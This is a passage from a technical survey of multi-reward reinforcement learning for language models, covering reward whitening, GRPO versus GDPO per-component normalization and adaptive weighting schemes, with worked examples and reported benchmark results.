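Early in training, whitening helps the harder component. When half the answers are well formatted and 2% are correct, the format gradient is 13 times the correctness gradient without whitening and only 3.6 times with it. Later, whitening keeps the gradient for the easy component from vanishing. At 99% format compliance, that gradient would be almost zero, but whitening makes it ten times as large by widening the reward gap between right and wrong format from one point to ten. A correct answer in the wrong format then scores far below a wrong answer in the right format, even if the whitened rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by 2 and the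 stated weights are equal. That may be acceptable if the format check is reliable. If the check sometimes rejects a good answer by mistake, each mistake lowers the reward by ten points instead of one.

### Outliers and small batches

A single extreme score inflates the σ that divides every score. Suppose 511 reward model scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we add one score of 50. The standard deviation of all 512 rises to 2.4, so whitening shrinks the other scores to 41% of their normal size. If the sum also includes a verifier with its own divisor, the reward model contributes about a sixth as much variance as it did in the previous step, in every group except the one with the outlier. In that group, the outlier has a z-score of 20.6 and outweighs everything else.

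PopArt's running average limits how large a whitened value can be. If each new value has a weight of β in the average, no whitened value can be further from zero than √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.0001. PopArt updates the statistics before the network, so even a value far beyond anything seen before can't produce an unlimited step. The bound is loose, though, and van Hasselt and colleagues left open whether the mean and variance are the best statistics.

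Small batches add noise even without outliers. The standard deviation estimated from 32 normally distributed scores is typically off by about 13%, from 64 scores by 9%, and from 512 by 3%. A component's effective weight depends on the square of its scale, so a 13% error in the divisor changes its variance in the sum by about a quarter.

### Prompts that pay in different units

Many training batches mix tasks. Suppose half the answers in a batch are to maths problems, where a verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1 equally often, and the other half are to chat prompts, where a reward model's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The whole batch has a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 2.68. After whitening, a correct maths answer gets −0.65, a wrong one −1.03 and an average chat answer +0.84.

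Every maths answer now has a negative reward, including the correct ones. A separate baseline for each prompt would remove that offset. Without one, the offset's effect still averages out over many samples, as any constant's does, but it adds noise to each update. *REINFORCE++* (2025) has a variant that samples one answer per prompt and uses only the batch mean as its baseline, so its updates would have this extra noise. According to the paper, whitening over the whole batch is more stable and more robust to outliers than whitening within small groups.

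A baseline doesn't fix the difference in scale. Whitening the maths rewards alone would put right and wrong answers 2 points apart, but whitening the mixed batch puts them 0.37 apart. In the whitened batch, chat rewards have a standard deviation of 0.75 and maths rewards 0.19, so chat has four times the influence, purely because of the unit the reward model uses.

The clearest evidence for keeping separate statistics comes from games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on 57 Atari games with very different scoring. They argued that one mean and standard deviation weren't enough, so they tracked a pair for each game. The figures below are the agent's median score across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

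| Rewards during training | Without PopArt | With PopArt for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped to a narrow range | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Raw | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With raw rewards, the agent without PopArt showed almost no learning in the median game. Clipping didn't fully solve the problem, since games also differ in how often they give rewards and in how well the agent already plays them. This is a good argument for giving maths and chat separate statistics. It is weaker evidence about several rewards for one answer, because no single move made the agent give up points in one game to win them in another.

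### Libraries and recipes in 2025 and 2026

Training libraries mostly whiten the final advantages. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open training library, lists reward normalization among its PPO tricks, along with advantage normalization using one mean and standard deviation shared by all processors. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the PPO code in TRL, Hugging Face's library, whitens advantages and describes this as important. The PPO examples in Lambert's book and in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also whiten advantages, and a comment in Lambert's code marks the step as optional but stable. If a developer adds five rewards and passes the total to such code, the training steps will be a sensible size, but the imbalance between the rewards will remain the same.

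Training recipes that combine several rewards increasingly normalize each one before summing them, though they use different statistics to do so. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) converts two auxiliary bonuses to z-scores over the batch, multiplies each by 0.1 and adds them to an unnormalized main reward. This puts the two bonuses on the same scale, but their influence relative to the main reward still depends on how much that reward varies. If every answer in a group received the same main reward, the bonuses alone would determine that group's update under standard GRPO.

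*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes its method as group normalization in the style of GDPO, but its formula uses each reward's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. If a batch contains more than one prompt, a reward that varies mainly between prompts will have too little influence when comparing images for the same prompt.

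GDPO normalizes each component within its group, then whitens the sum over the batch. Liu and colleagues added the whitening step so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. For example, the sum of four uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of 2, and whitening brings it back to 1 without changing the balance among the four. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, both adopted this order.

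## Normalizing each reward within its group before adding

Per-component normalization divides each reward component by its spread within the group, which is the spread that matters in GRPO, and then adds the components. Ichihara and colleagues published this method in 2025 as MO-GRPO. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which includes stated weights and a final step over the whole batch.

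### The steps

At each training step, GDPO does the following:

1. It scores every rollout on every component and keeps the scores separate.
2. Within each group, it turns each component's scores into z-scores, using that component's mean and standard deviation in the group.
3. It multiplies each z-score by the component's stated weight and adds up the results for each rollout.
4. It subtracts the batch mean from these totals and divides by their standard deviation over the batch. The result is the advantage.

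MO-GRPO has no stated weights and no batch step. With weights of 1, the four-rollout group gets these z-scores and totals before the batch step:

| Rollout | Verifier | Reward model | Format | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −1.34 | +0.58 | +0.24 | −1.52 |
| B | +1.00 | −0.45 | +0.58 | +1.13 | −0.17 |
| C | −1.00 | +0.45 | +0.58 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| D | −1.00 | +1.34 | −1.73 | −1.39 | +1.18 |

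The correct answers A and B now lead, and D, which fails both checks, comes last. With the plain sum, the verifier's weight had to exceed 5 to put both correct answers ahead of both wrong ones, but now it only has to exceed 0.89. A leads C by only 0.21, though, because A's poor reward model score offsets most of its credit for a correct answer.

The totals in each group average zero, so their batch mean is also zero, and the batch step only divides every total by the same number. Groups whose components score the same answers highly therefore get larger advantages than groups whose components score different answers highly, whereas GRPO gives every group the same spread. In the example of detail and brevity, GRPO turned a difference of 0.01 into an advantage of 1.73, while per-component normalization keeps the totals within 0.004 of zero. Liu and colleagues report that runs without the batch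 step occasionally failed to converge.

The batch step also preserves the effect of a small weight in uniform groups, where GRPO cancels it. Suppose the verifier has a weight of 1 and an uncorrelated style score has a weight of 0.1. The totals have a standard deviation of about 1 in mixed groups and 0.1 in uniform ones. If half the groups are uniform, the batch step scales these to 1.41 and 0.14, so style stays minor. But if 99% of the groups are uniform, the batch's standard deviation is small, and the standard deviation of the style advantages in uniform groups rises to 0.71. If all the groups are uniform, it reaches 1, as in GRPO. The protection is therefore weakest on tasks the model almost never solves, where the prediction reward dominated the ALFWorld agents' training.

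### How evenly it spreads influence

Theorem 2 of Ichihara and colleagues gives the correlation between component i and the normalized total A:

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of components, Zᵢ is the sum of component i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of the correlations between all pairs, with each pair counted twice. The formula follows because each z-score has variance 1. The sum of K z-scores therefore has variance K + Y, and the covariance of component i's z-score with that sum is 1 + Zᵢ.

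If the K normalized components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the total, which is 0.71 for two components, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. Each then has an effective weight of 1/K. If developers also assign weights to the components, the effective weights are proportional to the squares of the assigned weights. With assigned weights of 2 and 1, the first component therefore accounts for 80% of the variation in the total, not 67%.

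Normalizing doesn't give correlated components equal influence. In the four-rollout group, the correlations with the total are 0.76 for the verifier, 0.89 for the format check and −0.74 for the reward model. The verifier and the format check mostly agree with each other and disagree with the reward model, so together they outweigh it, and the update would lower the reward model's average score. Developers can create the same effect by accident. For example, if they add one correctness score and two perfectly correlated brevity scores, each brevity score has an effective weight of 40% and correctness has 20%.

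Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward component by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change how MO-GRPO ranks the answers in a group. The z-scores stay the same, so the arbitrary zero point and unit of a reward model no longer matter. For example, a verifier that gives 10 and −10 has the same effect as one that gives 1 and 0.

But the same cancellation removes any weight that developers have written into a scoring function. A format check that gives 0.1 points has as much influence as one that gives a full point. Developers who switch from GRPO to GDPO have to apply such weights to the z-scores instead.

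### NVIDIA's argument about collapsing rewards

Liu and colleagues justify GDPO mainly by arguing that adding the rewards first loses information. In their example, there are two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, and gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all zeros. They argue that a rollout should get a stronger push when it earns both rewards and the other earns neither than when it leads by only one reward. GDPO makes this distinction, with totals before the batch step of ±1.41 for (0, 2) and ±0.71 for (0, 1).

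Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes these cases, giving advantages of ±1 and ±0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they find that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than either version of GRPO.

In one example, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO gives each reward non-zero z-scores, but with equal weights they cancel, because the second set is the negative of the first. The methods differ for a group of four rollouts where one is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one fails both checks. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives the correct answer a total of 0.73 and each well-formatted one 0.42, because fewer rollouts in this group are correct than well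 formatted.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards. It proves that GRPO can't distinguish two combinations of rewards with the same sum, whereas per-component normalization generally can. However, GDPO also reduces each rollout to one number, so some different combinations must still get the same advantage. The distinctions GDPO preserves matter only if they are useful for training. Their number doesn't measure quality, since adding a component of random numbers would give nearly every rollout its own advantage.

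### Tool calls, maths and code

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using 4,000 examples and 100 steps. Each cell gives average accuracy on a function-calling benchmark, then the share of correctly formatted answers. The trained models' figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.88% / 4.74% | 30.18% / 76.33% | 32.81% / 80.66% |
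| 3 billion parameters | 31.90% / 58.37% | 39.20% / 81.64% | 40.87% / 82.23% |

GDPO leads on both measures for both models, but its lead is smaller for the larger model, with 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The correctness reward ranged over six points in this experiment and the format reward over one, so GDPO also removed a difference in scale. We can't tell from this experiment whether the gain came from removing that difference or from the finer distinctions between rollouts.

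In the maths runs, both rewards were 0 or 1. GDPO beat GRPO on AIME by 2.3 to 6.3 points, but all three untrained models, which had no length limit, scored 0.4 to 6.8 points higher than GDPO. For the other four benchmarks, the table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained or lost in training, with the GRPO result listed before the GDPO result.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B |
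|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.7 / +1.9 | +0.5 / +0.3 | −0.7 / −0.7 |
| AMC | +2.5 / +7.0 | +0.9 / +1.1 | +0.7 / −0.2 |
| Minerva | +5.1 / +5.6 | +3.4 / +4.0 | +1.7 / +1.2 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.2 / +2.5 | +2.0 / +1.5 | +1.1 / +1.8 |

For the smallest model, GDPO scores higher than GRPO on every benchmark. For the two larger models, GRPO scores higher in four of the eight comparisons outside AIME and GDPO in three, with one tie, and every gap is under a point. GDPO leads on AIME by 2.9 and 2.3 points for these two models, but those leads are uncertain. AIME has 30 problems a year, and with 16 answers to each, sampling alone can give a score a standard error of up to 2.3 points. GDPO's advantage on length is more consistent, as its models exceeded the 4,000-token limit less often than GRPO's in all 15 comparisons.

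Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of tests a program passed, and another was a point for length that only programs passing every test could earn. In a second pair of runs, they added a point for code that ran without errors.

| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards (GRPO / GDPO) | Tests passed, three rewards | Over the length limit, three rewards | Code with errors, three rewards |
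|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 / 68.3 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 11.2 / 8.5 | 20.3 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 65.8 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 19.3 / 15.8 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 / 71.2 | 69.5 / 69.4 | 16.9 / 13.6 | 2.5 / 1.8 |
| TACO | 45.1 / 48.4 | 44.4 / 45.1 | 14.7 / 10.6 | 30.0 / 28.0 |

With two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With three, GDPO only matched GRPO on tests but did better on length and errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 3.3 points on TACO, while GRPO's rose on three of them. One possible reason, based on Theorem 2, is that adding an uncorrelated third reward under GDPO reduces the effective weight of each of the other two from a half to a third, even if the new reward matters less to the developers. Single runs can't confirm this, but it would be easy to test by lowering the third reward's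 weight.

The title page of the GDPO paper lists implementations for the training libraries TRL (from Hugging Face), verl and NeMo-RL (from NVIDIA). The method needs no extra model or rollouts, but it does need each reward's separate score, so a training program can't use it if the reward code returns only the total.

### Tests by other researchers

The clearest test outside NVIDIA is in *Two is better than one*, which uses two rewards: a vote among the model's own answers and the model's certainty. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B twice with the same settings, changing only whether they normalized the rewards before or after adding them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% when they normalized before adding and 69.4% when they normalized after. At step 280, it was 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively.

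They also measured how strongly each reward pushed the model. At every step, they split the training loss into one part per reward and computed each part's gradient with respect to the token log-probabilities. With the plain sum, the certainty reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times the size of the vote reward's throughout training. With per-component normalization, the two gradients were similar in size.

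This probe measures gradients only at the token probabilities, where each token's gradient is the rollout's rescaled reward times a factor that both rewards share. It therefore mostly measures how much each reward varies, and normalizing each reward separately makes that variation equal by design. The accuracy curves are better evidence that the imbalance does harm, though each comes from one run.

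Per-component normalization alone didn't keep this model stable. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Accuracy held up only when the researchers also penalized changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the outputs uniform. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model didn't collapse on GSM8K, but its MATH500 accuracy fell from a peak of 64.6% to 47.4%.

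Ye and colleagues, at Apple, tested the method on image captions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen vision model. They gave each caption three scores from 0 to 1, for the share of its claims that were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and the quality of its language. Training on the plain sum of these scores made the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was before this training. DCScore measures accuracy and completeness, CaptionQA tests whether questions about the image can be answered from the caption, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

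| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Plain sum, then GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Per-component normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

All three rewards had the same range, so a mismatch in range can't explain this failure. The shorter captions suggest that the reward for correct claims may have dominated, since a caption that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ye and colleagues don't report how much each reward varied within groups, which would show whether this happened. They attribute the failure to GRPO losing fine distinctions when it adds the rewards. The CapArena scores are noisy, since the same configuration scores −19.0 instead of −12.0 elsewhere in the paper, but the gap between the two methods is about 60 points.

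In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this normalization to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in several tokens at each pass. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for correctness (1 or −1) and for speed, measured in tokens per pass. Before this training, the model answered 88.9% of GSM8K problems correctly at 2.85 tokens per pass. The full method raised these figures to 90.3% and 5.58. Without normalizing each reward separately, the model reached 85.3% and 4.96.

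They expected the correctness reward to dominate the plain sum because of its coarse steps. That would make answers slower but not less accurate, yet the run without normalization was both slower and less accurate. Leaving out an extra training loss on correct answers reduced accuracy to 80.7%, a larger drop than leaving out the normalization caused. They also discarded every group without a correct answer, because the speed reward alone would determine the update for that group.

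Chen and colleagues report that training with GDPO instead of GRPO improved accuracy on questions about images by 2% on average. Ye and colleagues weighted all three rewards equally in the captioning test, and *Two is better than one* also weighted its two rewards equally. A developer with time to run a sweep would want GDPO compared with a plain sum that uses tuned weights.

### What equal influence costs

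Normalizing each reward separately gives the rewards equal influence, which is a design decision like any other set of weights. If a developer adds a small bonus for tidy headings to a correctness reward, the two will have equal influence unless the developer gives the bonus a lower weight after normalizing.

Normalization also changes which noisy components do harm. In the plain sum, a component of pure noise with a standard deviation of 10 reduced the correlation between a verifier and the advantage from 1 to 0.05. Normalizing each component raises this to 0.71. But if the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, it barely affects the plain sum, and the verifier's correlation stays at almost 1. Normalization lowers this to 0.71 too, because it makes the noise as large as the verifier's signal, so developers have to find and remove meaningless components themselves.

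*Two is better than one* avoids part of this problem for a minor component, its format bonus. It adds the bonus to the vote reward with a weight of 0.1 and normalizes the two together, so the bonus stays small relative to the vote in most groups.

Components that nearly every rollout gets right are a harder case. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format, the format score has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the one failure gets a z-score of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. If half the group is correct and the badly formatted rollout is one of the correct ones, its z-scores add up to −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.74. GRPO with the plain sum gives both rollouts an advantage of −0.88.

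Even at 99% compliance, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure. The push on the group as a whole is weaker than the −3.87 suggests. With 0/1 rewards and z-scores, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is about half as strong as the push towards correctness in an evenly split group, though most of it falls on a single rollout.

This can be useful, and it probably helps explain why GDPO's models broke the length limit less often than GRPO's, and why their longest answers kept getting shorter while GRPO's grew. A token count always correctly identifies answers that are too long, but a format check might wrongly reject 1% of well-formed answers. Those rejections would never stop, so in about 15% of groups, training would keep punishing a good answer almost four times as hard as a wrong one.

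### Estimating a spread from a few rollouts

A single group gives only a rough estimate of a component's spread. For normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 39% with 4 rollouts, 26% with 8 and 18% with 16. The error differs between components, so their balance changes at random from group to group.

With two rollouts, normalization removes the size of the difference between their rewards. On each component, the higher-scoring rollout gets +1 and the other gets −1, so a reward model's 0.01-point preference for one answer counts as much as a verifier passing one and failing the other. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation runs, MO-GRPO did almost as well with two rollouts as with six, so the harm from losing this information may be modest when both components carry useful information.

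The balance also depends on which other answers are in the group. Suppose A is correct with a reward model score of 0, and B is wrong with a score of 2. If the third answer is wrong and scores 10, the reward model's scores are widely spread, so normalization shrinks B's two-point lead and A's total is 1.66 higher than B's. If the third answer is wrong and scores 1, the spread is narrow and B's total is 0.33 higher. A plain sum with fixed weights ranks A and B the same way whatever the third answer scores. With per-component normalization, the number of reward model points needed to offset a correct answer varies between groups, so the method doesn't correspond to any single reward that training maximizes.

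When every rollout in a group gets the same score on a component, the z-score is zero divided by zero. GDPO's published z-score formula doesn't cover this case. It makes sense to count the component as zero, since it can't distinguish the answers. Most of the later papers do this by adding a small constant to the denominator, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a format reward that is always 1.

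The constant doesn't help with a component that is almost uniform. A single failure among 16 rollouts gives a standard deviation of 0.24, far larger than the usual constant of around 0.000001. Raising the constant to 0.25 would reduce the z-score of that failure from −3.87 to −1.91. But it would shrink the z-scores of a 0/1 check a great deal and those of a reward model with a spread of 5 hardly at all, so the units of the components would matter again.

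## Changing the weights during training

Per-component normalization gives a reward the same share of the update whether the model is still learning it or has mastered it. Developers can give a mastered reward a smaller weight, but the right weight depends on how far training has progressed. In the model with one parameter per reward, the format gradient was 13 times the correctness gradient at the start and about a thirteenth of it later, so a weight that balances the two at the start is later off by a factor of about 160.

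Developers also can't always predict which reward will improve first. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to call tools, with equal weights on correctness and format. The format score stayed near zero until correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30, and then began to climb. Most reports describe format improving first. The order may have reversed because the correctness score spanned six points and the format score only one.

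Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, add a geometric argument against fixed weights. Suppose training could end in one of three models. One scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on brevity, one scores the reverse, and one scores 0.45 on both. Any weighted average gives the balanced model 0.45 and at least one of the others 0.5 or more, so no fixed weights make it the best of the three. The argument is weaker for language models, because a model that samples its answers could mix the two extremes equally and average 0.5 on both.

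Methods that change the weights during training base the changes on how far a reward is from its maximum, how widely its scores vary, or how training as a whole is going. Safe RLHF, an older, related method, adjusts its multiplier according to a limit on harm that developers set.

### Weights that follow the headroom

In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang and colleagues propose SA-MRPO, which shrinks a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. It keeps GDPO's steps but recalculates each component's weight at every training step. Developers first fix the component's lowest and highest possible scores, which give the saturation ratio

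s = (batch mean − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

SA-MRPO then multiplies the component's z-scores by w(1 − s)^γ, where w is the stated weight and γ sets the strength of the discount.

The headroom, 1 − s, is the part of the range that the model has not yet earned. With γ = 0, the method is GDPO. If γ = 0.75 and the averages are 0.98 for format and 0.30 for correctness, the factors are 0.02^0.75 = 0.053 and 0.70^0.75 = 0.765, so format's weight is about 7% of correctness's. Effective weights are proportional to the squares of the weights, so when both components vary and are uncorrelated, format accounts for about 0.5% of the variation.

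When every response in a group has the same correctness score, the format reward still determines the direction of the update, but with about a fourteenth of the strength that a varying correctness score would have. As in GDPO, this protection fails if nearly every group is uniform.

The discount can also reverse the direction in which training pushes a rollout. Take a rollout that two components pull in opposite directions, and suppose that the more saturated one pulls χ times as hard at γ = 0. Let b₁ be its headroom and b₂ the larger headroom of the other. The rollout's advantage changes sign at

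γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁)

Wang and colleagues prove this for a rollout that the saturated component favours, and reversing all the signs gives the opposite case. In the group of 16 with one badly formatted but correct answer, that answer's z-scores were −3.87 for format and +1 for correctness, so χ is 3.87. With headrooms of 0.02 and 0.70, γ* is 0.38. At γ = 0.75, the answer's total rises from −2.87 to +0.56, compared with −0.75 for a wrong answer in the right format. If the format check had rejected the correct answer by mistake, the error would now lower its total only a little.

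*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model scores one by one. For each group of eight rollouts, the method compares every pair under the ordinary weights and totals the wins and losses. It then estimates each criterion's saturation P by averaging its scores over the group, counting the strongest rollouts more heavily. It multiplies each criterion's weight by (1 − P + ε)², where ε is a small constant, and compares the pairs again with the new weights. Ignoring ε, a criterion with P = 0.95 gets 1% of the weight of one with P = 0.5 if their original weights were equal.

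Huang and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes and tested them on six benchmarks. They tried two versions of their method, which start from different base weights. The better of the two beat the best fixed-weight method in all 18 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.4 to 2.5 points for each model. The gains came where the method should produce them, on criteria that the untrained model handled badly. For the 7-billion-parameter model on general prompts, the pass rate on these criteria was 47.4%, against 39.2% with fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria was 88.2%, against 88.6%.

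The most direct evidence that the weights need to change during training is an ablation by Huang and colleagues on the same model. Their full method averaged 48.62 over four benchmarks. When they calculated the new weights once and then froze them, the average was 46.04, almost the same as the 46.15 they got with equal fixed weights.

### Weights that follow the spread

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat a wide spread of scores as a sign that a reward has something to teach. Within each group, they multiply each component's z-scores by

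wᵢσᵢ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation in the group. But a z-score is a deviation from the mean divided by σᵢ, so multiplying by σᵢ undoes the normalization. What remains is the plain weighted sum minus its group mean, divided by the total of the weighted standard deviations:

A = (R − mean of R) / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

GRPO's advantage has the same numerator as DVAO's but divides it by the standard deviation of R. An identity in Jiang and colleagues' appendix implies this, and they prove that DVAO's advantage is never larger than GRPO's. Within a group, DVAO ranks the rollouts exactly as the plain sum does, and every component keeps the effective weight it has in that sum, although Jiang and colleagues present DVAO as a way to balance rewards. In the four-rollout group, DVAO gives A to D advantages of −0.71, −0.08, 0.24 and 0.55, so D, which fails both checks,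 still has the highest advantage.

DVAO does change how much each group counts. When components vary in opposite directions, the total of their spreads is much larger than the spread of their sum, so DVAO's advantages are smaller than GRPO's. In the detail and brevity example, where GRPO turned a difference of 0.01 into an advantage of 1.73, DVAO's advantages stay below 0.01. But when only a style bonus varies within a group, both denominators equal the bonus's weighted spread, so the two methods give identical advantages.

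Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on maths for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each answer received one point if it was correct and one if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. Each cell shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, followed by the share of answers within the limit.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 90.4% | 33.3% / 94.3% |
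| Correctness only | 39.9% / 77.8% | 52.6% / 63.5% |
| Plain sum with GRPO | 39.0% / 96.4% | 46.3% / 98.7% |
| Per-component normalization, no batch step | 38.8% / 96.2% | 45.4% / 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% / 97.8% | 14.7% / 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% / 99.9% | 47.5% / 99.9% |

DVAO beats the plain sum by 3.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger. Both methods produce the same rankings within each group, so the lead comes either from DVAO's smaller steps on groups where the rewards conflict or from chance, and the table has no error bars. The GDPO result is probably not a fair measure of the method. GDPO differs from the method in the row above only in a factor shared by the whole batch, yet it ends far below the untrained model. A step size that suited the other methods but not GDPO, or a bug in the code, would explain this better than the balance between rewards.

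He and colleagues' method, SAW, corrects for scale with the coefficient of variation, a component's standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. Each component's weight is its share of the sum of these coefficients. Developers can apply the weights to the raw rewards before GRPO or to the z-scores in GDPO. He and colleagues use four made-up rollouts to show why the weights are needed. One reward is nearly saturated, and its scores differ from the mean by only up to 0.05. Per-component normalization still turns these differences into z-scores of up to 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 given to the only rollout that shows early progress on the other skill.

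For a component whose reward is 0 or 1, with pass rate p, SAW's coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying it by the component's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives 1 − p. SAW is therefore a headroom rule on raw 0/1 rewards, as strong as SA-MRPO at γ = 1, provided the spread within groups matches the spread over the batch.

The gains He and colleagues report are small. On a function-calling benchmark, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter model. It raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% and from 35.58% to 36.62%, respectively. On summaries scored out of 20, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80, the same score GDPO reached without SAW. These figures are averages over four evaluations, not four training runs.

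Adding a constant to every score changes the coefficient, so SAW first subtracts each reward's lowest possible score. A reward model has no lowest possible score, so any floor is a guess. If its scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is 0.17 with a floor of −10 and 0.05 with a floor of −40, so the guess can change the weight more than threefold.

### Weights that follow training progress

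Lu and colleagues propose two methods. One keeps a record of the best trade-offs that the model has reached on a validation set, meaning results that no other result beats on every reward at once. After each step it measures how much the newest model enlarges the region that those results cover, ΔHV, and multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 when nothing improved and approaches 2 after a large gain. It applies to every component equally, so it doesn't change their relative weights and works like a learning rate that rises after progress. GRPO cancels even that effect when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

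The results fit this reading. When Qwen3-8B was trained on maths with GRPO under three sets of stated weights, its accuracy changed by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points, which looks like noise. With REINFORCE, which has no such division, the method improved accuracy, length and clarity together under two of the three sets and lowered accuracy under the third.

The other method does change the balance between the rewards. As He and colleagues describe it, it calculates a separate gradient for each reward at every step and raises the weights of rewards whose gradients agree with the overall direction. This takes an extra pass through the model for each reward. In their tests with two rewards, the method lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%, compared with less than 3% for SAW. It helped their smaller tool-calling model but lowered the larger one's accuracy under GRPO from 36.27% to 35.60%.

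### Where the rules disagree

The table gives the weight of a 0/1 format check relative to a 0/1 correctness check when each rule acts on z-scores, assuming that each check's pass rate is the same for every prompt.

| Stage of training | DVAO | SAW | SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format 50%, correct 2% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Format 98%, correct 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Format 98%, correct 30% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

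Early in training, DVAO gives format more than three times as much weight as correctness, because scores vary most when half the answers pass. SAW instead gives correctness seven times as much weight as format. Once format is nearly perfect, SAW and SA-MRPO both strongly favour correctness. DVAO weights format and correctness equally when only 2% of answers are correct, and at 30% it favours correctness, though much less than the other two.

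Weighting by headroom and weighting by spread also give different results on graded scores. Suppose a judge gives every answer about 0.5 for style, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 30% of answers are correct. SAW gives style 3% of correctness's weight because the style scores hardly vary. SA-MRPO gives style 78% of correctness's weight because style scores could still rise by half the range, and its z-scores also scale the judge's tiny differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

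### Seven methods on one task

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rewards were correctness and a length score that is full up to 1,024 tokens and falls to zero at 2,048. One of the methods, GD²PO, discards advantages that conflict between rewards. The average covers four maths benchmarks, including AIME 2024, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation across training runs.

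| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 | – |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 8.3% | 834 | 2 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 15.0% | 478 | 2 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 11.1% | 508 | 3 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 22.2% | 487 | 3 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 25.6% | 574 | 3 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 25.6% | 855 | 3 |
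| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 28.3% | 856 | 2 |

Only SA-MRPO beat the untrained model's average accuracy, by 2.1 points, and every trained model lost at least 21 points on AIME. The length reward still reduced accuracy on the problems that need the longest reasoning. SA-MRPO's average rose because accuracy improved on the easier benchmarks, where some of the gain may come from answers that now finish before the 4,096-token cap.

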